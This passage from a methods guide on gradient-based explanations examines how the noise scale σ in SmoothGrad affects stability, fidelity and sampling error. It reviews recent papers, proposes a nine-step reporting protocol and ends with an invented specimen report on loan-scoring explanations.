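No plot in the sweep measures fidelity. For these smooth networks, the two methods agree in expectation at every σ, so the distance between them is entirely sampling error. When σ is small, reducing it tenfold reduces the required n about a hundredfold. The plot of this distance is useful for choosing n but not σ, because the smallest σ tested would always look best.

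### Why a small noise scale can look stable

The stability plots seem to conflict with the paper's theorem. At small σ, the theorem gives its weakest guarantee of input stability, but the measured distances settled with the fewest copies.

The conflict disappears once we separate the two sources of distance. Let w(x) be the expected explanation at x, and ŵ(x) the estimate from n copies. With fresh noise for each input, SmoothGrad satisfies

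E‖ŵ(x′) − ŵ(x)‖² = ‖w(x′) − w(x)‖² + (V(x) + V(x′))/n

where V is the variance of the gradient across noisy copies, added up over the features. The theorem limits only the first term. The second is sampling error, which usually grows with σ and vanishes as n increases.

The one-feature model f(x) = Φ(x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, shows both effects. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between its SmoothGrad scores at x = 1 and x = 1.1.

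| Copies per explanation | σ² = 0.01 | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| No sampling error | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.011 |

The smallest σ² looks the most stable with 10 copies but the least stable with 1,000. The theorem concerns the bottom row. The distance for the smallest σ² hardly changes from the start, so it "stabilises" fastest, but it settles at more than twice the level of the largest σ².

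We can estimate the number of noisy copies, n, at which sampling error stops dominating in Agarwal and colleagues' set-up, where each neighbour differs from the input by noise of standard deviation 0.1 per feature. If the model has constant second derivatives whose squares sum to K, the mean squared distance between the expected explanations is 0.01K, and sampling error adds 2σ²K/n. The two are equal at n = 200σ², which is 200 copies for σ² = 1 but only 2 for σ² = 0.01. Their networks were not quadratic, and their plots use the largest L1 distance among ten neighbours, but both sources still contribute to the distances.

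An analyst comparing stability across noise scales should use the level at which each curve flattens, not how soon it flattens. Using the same noise draws for both inputs also helps, because much of the sampling error then cancels. In the example, with 10 copies at σ² = 1, sharing the noise lowers the measured distance from 0.061 to about 0.012, close to the true value of 0.011.

### Similarity to a reference setting

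Researchers can also report how much the map changes when σ moves away from a reference value. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared SmoothGrad maps made at σ = 0.2 with maps made at 0.1 and 0.3. They used four networks (GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained, or "robust", version of each) and 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four classified correctly.

They divided each map by its largest absolute value, then measured the similarity of each pair of maps using SSIM, the rank correlation between pixels, and the correlation between summaries of the edges in each map. The maps of the robust networks changed less. For the robust GoogLeNet, the average rank correlation was 2.5 times as high as for the ordinary one. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary network's average was at most 0.4, which is low for a change of 0.1 in σ.

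Some of that disagreement may come from using too few noisy copies rather than from σ. The maps used the default of 50 copies, and another experiment in the paper shows that the ordinary networks' maps had not converged at that number. Bansal and colleagues held σ at 0.15 and compared maps from 50 copies with maps from 100 to 800. The average SSIM was only 0.64 for GoogLeNet and 0.79 for ResNet-50, against 0.96 and 0.98 for the robust versions.

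The analysis lacks a control, which would be a second map computed at the reference σ with new noise. If two runs at σ = 0.2 have a similarity of 0.5, then a similarity of 0.4 between σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3 is weak evidence that σ matters. The control would also help interpret the paper's example photograph, where ResNet-50's maps became noisier as σ rose. With n fixed at 50, more noise in the copies could produce that pattern by itself.

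Bansal and colleagues also argue that changing σ should ideally leave the map unchanged. That is reasonable for an arbitrary setting such as a random seed, but σ determines which neighbourhood the explanation describes. Sarpong and Commey describe it as controlling the trade-off between locality and stability, and a setting with that role must be able to change the map. Low similarity between the maps at two noise scales means that the analyst has to justify the choice of σ, not that either map is wrong.

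### Five recent papers

Five papers from 2025 and 2026, all on gradient methods, show how varied reports can be. They are too few to represent the field.

Two of them, Ye and Farnia's work on retrained networks and Mehrpanah and colleagues' work on spectral properties, are already familiar. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a prediction back to pixels in the training images and smooths the resulting maps with SmoothGrad. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies SmoothGrad to agents that learn by trial and error. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) introduces Reveal-IG, which is related to Integrated Gradients and uses a path that ends at a noise scale σ.

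| Paper | Noise scales | Measures or basis for the choice | Models or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Farnia | 0 to 30% of the range; 15% for comparing networks | Distances between maps, SSIM, top-500 overlap | CIFAR-10, ImageNet |
| Mehrpanah and colleagues | Several scales, one chosen per image, and 10% | Pictures, match between spectra, deletion and insertion | ImageNet, Food101 |
| *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* | 5 to 20% of the range | Visual comparison, Smilkov and colleagues' advice | Image classifiers |
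| *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 0.1 | One stated setting, with 20 copies | Reinforcement-learning agents |
| *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* | Six values from 1/256 to 1 | Insertion minus deletion, share of attribution on the object, Sensitivity-n | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |

Some of these entries would be hard to reproduce. A range of 5 to 20% allows a fourfold difference in σ, and a wave in the model's output that keeps 82% of its height at the low end can keep only 4% at the high end. The reinforcement-learning paper gives σ = 0.1 for SmoothGrad, and in the same appendix uses σ² = 25 for the width of a blurring mask, which must be in pixels. A reported σ needs a unit and a statement of what the noise applies to.

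The Reveal-IG sweep is the most informative of the five for comparing settings, because it gives several measures with error margins at each σ. Sensitivity-n is the correlation between the attribution scores of a group of features and the change in output when those features are removed. Higher is better for every measure in the table.

| σ at the end of the path | Insertion minus deletion | Share on the object | Sensitivity-n |
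|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 0.104 | 0.537 | 0.035 |
| 0.0625 | 0.170 | 0.576 | 0.070 |
| 0.125 | 0.185 | 0.585 | 0.075 |
| 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.596 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | 0.606 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.597 | 0.054 |

The paper concludes that 0.25 performs best across the measures. The margins of error are about 0.008, 0.015 and 0.004 for the three columns, so the data clearly rule out 1/256 but barely separate 0.25 from 0.5. The share on the object is highest at 0.5, though by less than its margin of error. A range of 0.25 to 0.5 would be a fairer summary than a single best value.

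Much of the margin of error for each σ comes from differences between photographs, which affect the scores at every σ. When a sweep uses the same photographs throughout, the analyst can compare two values of σ by subtracting their scores for each photograph and reporting the average difference with its own margin of error. This usually makes the comparison much more precise.

The paper also reports an adaptive rule that chose σ separately for each image, by searching for a scale at which the model's average output stayed at or above 95% of its original value. The fixed value of 0.25 did better overall. An adaptive rule therefore needs to be compared with a good fixed value, not only with a default.

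### Why raw distances mislead

Many sweeps measure stability by the distance between two maps. Smoothing often shrinks a map's scores, which brings two smoothed maps closer together even if their patterns still differ.

Suppose one model computes Φ(x₁) and another computes Φ(x₂). They rely on entirely different features. To smooth the first, note that Φ(x₁ + ε) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z falls below x₁ + ε, or equivalently that Z − ε falls below x₁. Since Z − ε has variance 1 + σ², the smoothed function is Φ(x₁/√(1 + σ²)). Its slope at the origin is 0.399/√(1 + σ²), so the two maps are

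(0.399/√(1 + σ²), 0) and (0, 0.399/√(1 + σ²))

| σ | Distance between the maps | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0 |

The cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the maps, stays at 0 because the models' maps never highlight the same feature. The distance falls by 90%, which on its own would look like a large gain in stability.

Raw distance can also make agreement look worse as σ grows. For x³ and 1.1x³ at x = 0, the scores are 3σ² and 3.3σ². The gap between them grows a hundredfold as σ goes from 0.1 to 1, although the second score is always 10% larger than the first.

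Ye and Farnia's main curves have this weakness because they use distances that aren't divided by the size of the maps. Their stability error is the average Euclidean distance between the maps of two separately trained networks, so some of its fall as σ grows may come from shrinking scores. Their fidelity error can rise just because the scores shrink. For Φ(x₁) at the origin, it rises from 0 to 0.36 as σ goes from 0 to 10, although the map always points in the same direction.

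Their other scores show that smoothing does more than shrink the maps. The overlap between the maps' top 500 pixels depends only on how the pixels rank, and it rose in every comparison at 15% noise. They computed SSIM on greyscale images of the maps with a fixed range of 0 to 1. They also plotted both scores against σ for 512 ImageNet photographs, and noted that the strongest stabilising effect requires a suitable choice of σ. The distance curves keep falling as σ increases, so on their own they would suggest that more noise is always better.

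Scale-free scores have a weakness of their own, because they are sensitive to sampling error when the true map is faint. Let S be the squared length of the expected map and V/n the total variance of the sampling error. For two independent runs on the same input with many features, the cosine similarity is roughly

S/(S + V/n)

If the error is as large as the map, two runs on the *same* model have a similarity of only about 0.5, so the maps in a sweep should converge at each σ before their directions are compared.

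Even a converged, scale-free score does not prove that two models work in the same way. Bansal and colleagues compared ResNet-50's SmoothGrad maps with the plain gradients of its robust version. As they averaged over more noisy copies, the mean SSIM rose to as much as 1.4 times its unsmoothed value, although neither network had changed. They warn that smoothing can make different classifiers look alike. High similarity between maps is therefore a reason to test whether both models respond to the same changes.

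### A protocol

The following steps apply to SmoothGrad and C-LIME.

1. **Write down the question and the conclusion to test.** The question should name the size s of the changes it concerns. The conclusion should be specific enough to fail, such as "income has a larger effect than debt". Choosing the conclusion after seeing the maps makes it easy to pick one that happens to hold at most values of σ.

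2. **State the units and the preprocessing.** Say whether σ is absolute or a share of the range, and whether the range belongs to one input or to all valid inputs. Say whether the noise enters before or after normalisation. The report should also name the output that it explains, because a class probability and the score before the final probability step have different gradients.

3. **Sweep σ on a logarithmic grid.** Include 0 for SmoothGrad. C-LIME has no value at 0, because all its samples would be identical, so its grid has to start at a small positive σ. Doubling σ at each step is usually fine enough. Steps of ten could skip the whole range over which a wave in the model's output fades. Ye and Farnia used another sensible grid in one experiment, with equal steps in the square root of the relative noise level. It includes 0 and packs more values into the low end.

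4. **Reach convergence at each σ.** Use the doubling check separately at every scale and report the n it gives. It helps to draw one set of standard normal vectors z and use the noise σz throughout the sweep, so that neighbouring settings share most of their luck. A second run with new vectors then measures the error that remains.

5. **Report three measures together.** These are a scale-free similarity to the map at the chosen σ, neighbourhood fidelity (such as R² at scale s), and input or retraining stability. Any one of these can improve while another gets worse.

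6. **Keep the test neighbourhood fixed.** If the analyst measures R² at the same scale that produced each explanation, the test changes along with the thing it tests. On the rippled line at x = 0, this makes σ = 0.05 look better than σ = 0.2, even though its slope predicts changes of size 0.2 worse than no slope at all. The test should also use fresh noisy copies, because C-LIME's fit looks too good on the samples that produced it.

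7. **Show the spread across inputs.** An average can hide the whole effect. On the rippled line, smoothing lowers the slope at some inputs and raises it at others, but the average slope over a full ripple is 1 at every σ. Medians and percentiles for the change at each input would reveal this. Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem when they varied n: GoogLeNet's average error in locating the object was 0.27, while the error for a single photograph typically varied by 0.14 between settings. For retraining stability, the spread between networks matters too. Ye and Farnia trained three pairs of networks for each size of training set, and shaded one standard deviation around their curves.

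8. **Choose σ on held-out inputs.** If the question sets σ, the sweep only checks that choice and this step is unnecessary. Otherwise, the analyst should choose σ on one set of inputs and report the results on another. The best score in a sweep is partly luck. With six equally good settings whose errors are independent, the winner looks better than it is by about 1.3 standard errors on average. Shared inputs make the errors more alike and reduce this bias, but do not remove it.

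9. **Say where the conclusion holds.** Give the range of σ and the share of inputs for which it is true. In the earlier example of x₁³ + 2x₂ at x₁ = 0, the statement "x₂ matters more" holds only below σ ≈ 0.82. Someone asking about changes of 0.2 can rely on it, even though it does not survive the whole sweep. If the reversal came at σ = 0.22, a small error in the assumed size of the changes could overturn the answer.

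A sweep takes more computation than a single explanation, mainly because the largest scales tend to need the most copies. An analyst with limited compute can use fewer inputs or drop scales far from s. Using too few copies at every scale is a worse way to save computation, because a difference in sampling error can then look like a difference between explanations.

### A specimen report

The model, the data and all the numbers in this specimen are invented.

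> We tested whether income has a larger effect than existing debt on a neural network's loan scores, taken before the final probability step, when 12 features change independently by about a third of a standard deviation (£5,000 for income). We standardised the features using the training data before adding noise, so σ is in standard deviations, and we fixed it at 0.33 before running the sweep. We computed signed SmoothGrad explanations for 500 test applications, using the same random draws at every σ. We started at 200 copies and kept doubling until an explanation changed by less than 5% twice in a row; the table below gives the largest n that any application needed. A second run with new noise had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the first at every σ. R² measures how well an explanation predicts the network's output on 2,000 fresh copies at scale 0.33. Input stability is the cosine similarity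 between the explanations of an application and a neighbour that differs by noise of standard deviation 0.05 per feature. Income outranks debt for 81% of applications at σ = 0.33, 72% at half that scale and 84% at twice that scale, so the conclusion holds despite a moderate error in the size of the changes. It does not extend to very small changes, where income outranks debt for only 54% of applications. Stability keeps improving above σ = 0.33, but R² falls, so we did not use a larger value. Even at σ = 0.33, one application in ten has an R² below 0.56. For those applicants, we recommend running the network on the proposed change instead of relying on the explanation.
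>
> | σ | Largest n | Median similarity to σ = 0.33 | Median R² (10th to 90th percentile) | Median input stability | Applications where income outranks debt |
> |---|---|---|---|---|---|
> | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.72) | 0.85 | 54% |
> | 0.08 | 800 | 0.85 | 0.52 (−0.05 to 0.77) | 0.89 | 60% |
> | 0.17 | 800 | 0.94 | 0.69 (0.38 to 0.85) | 0.94 | 72% |
> | 0.33 | 1,600 | 1.00 | 0.79 (0.56 to 0.90) | 0.97 | 81% |
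> | 0.67 | 6,400 | 0.94 | 0.69 (0.41 to 0.84) | 0.99 | 84% |
> | 1.33 | 25,600 | 0.82 | 0.49 (0.20 to 0.68) | 0.99 | 88% |
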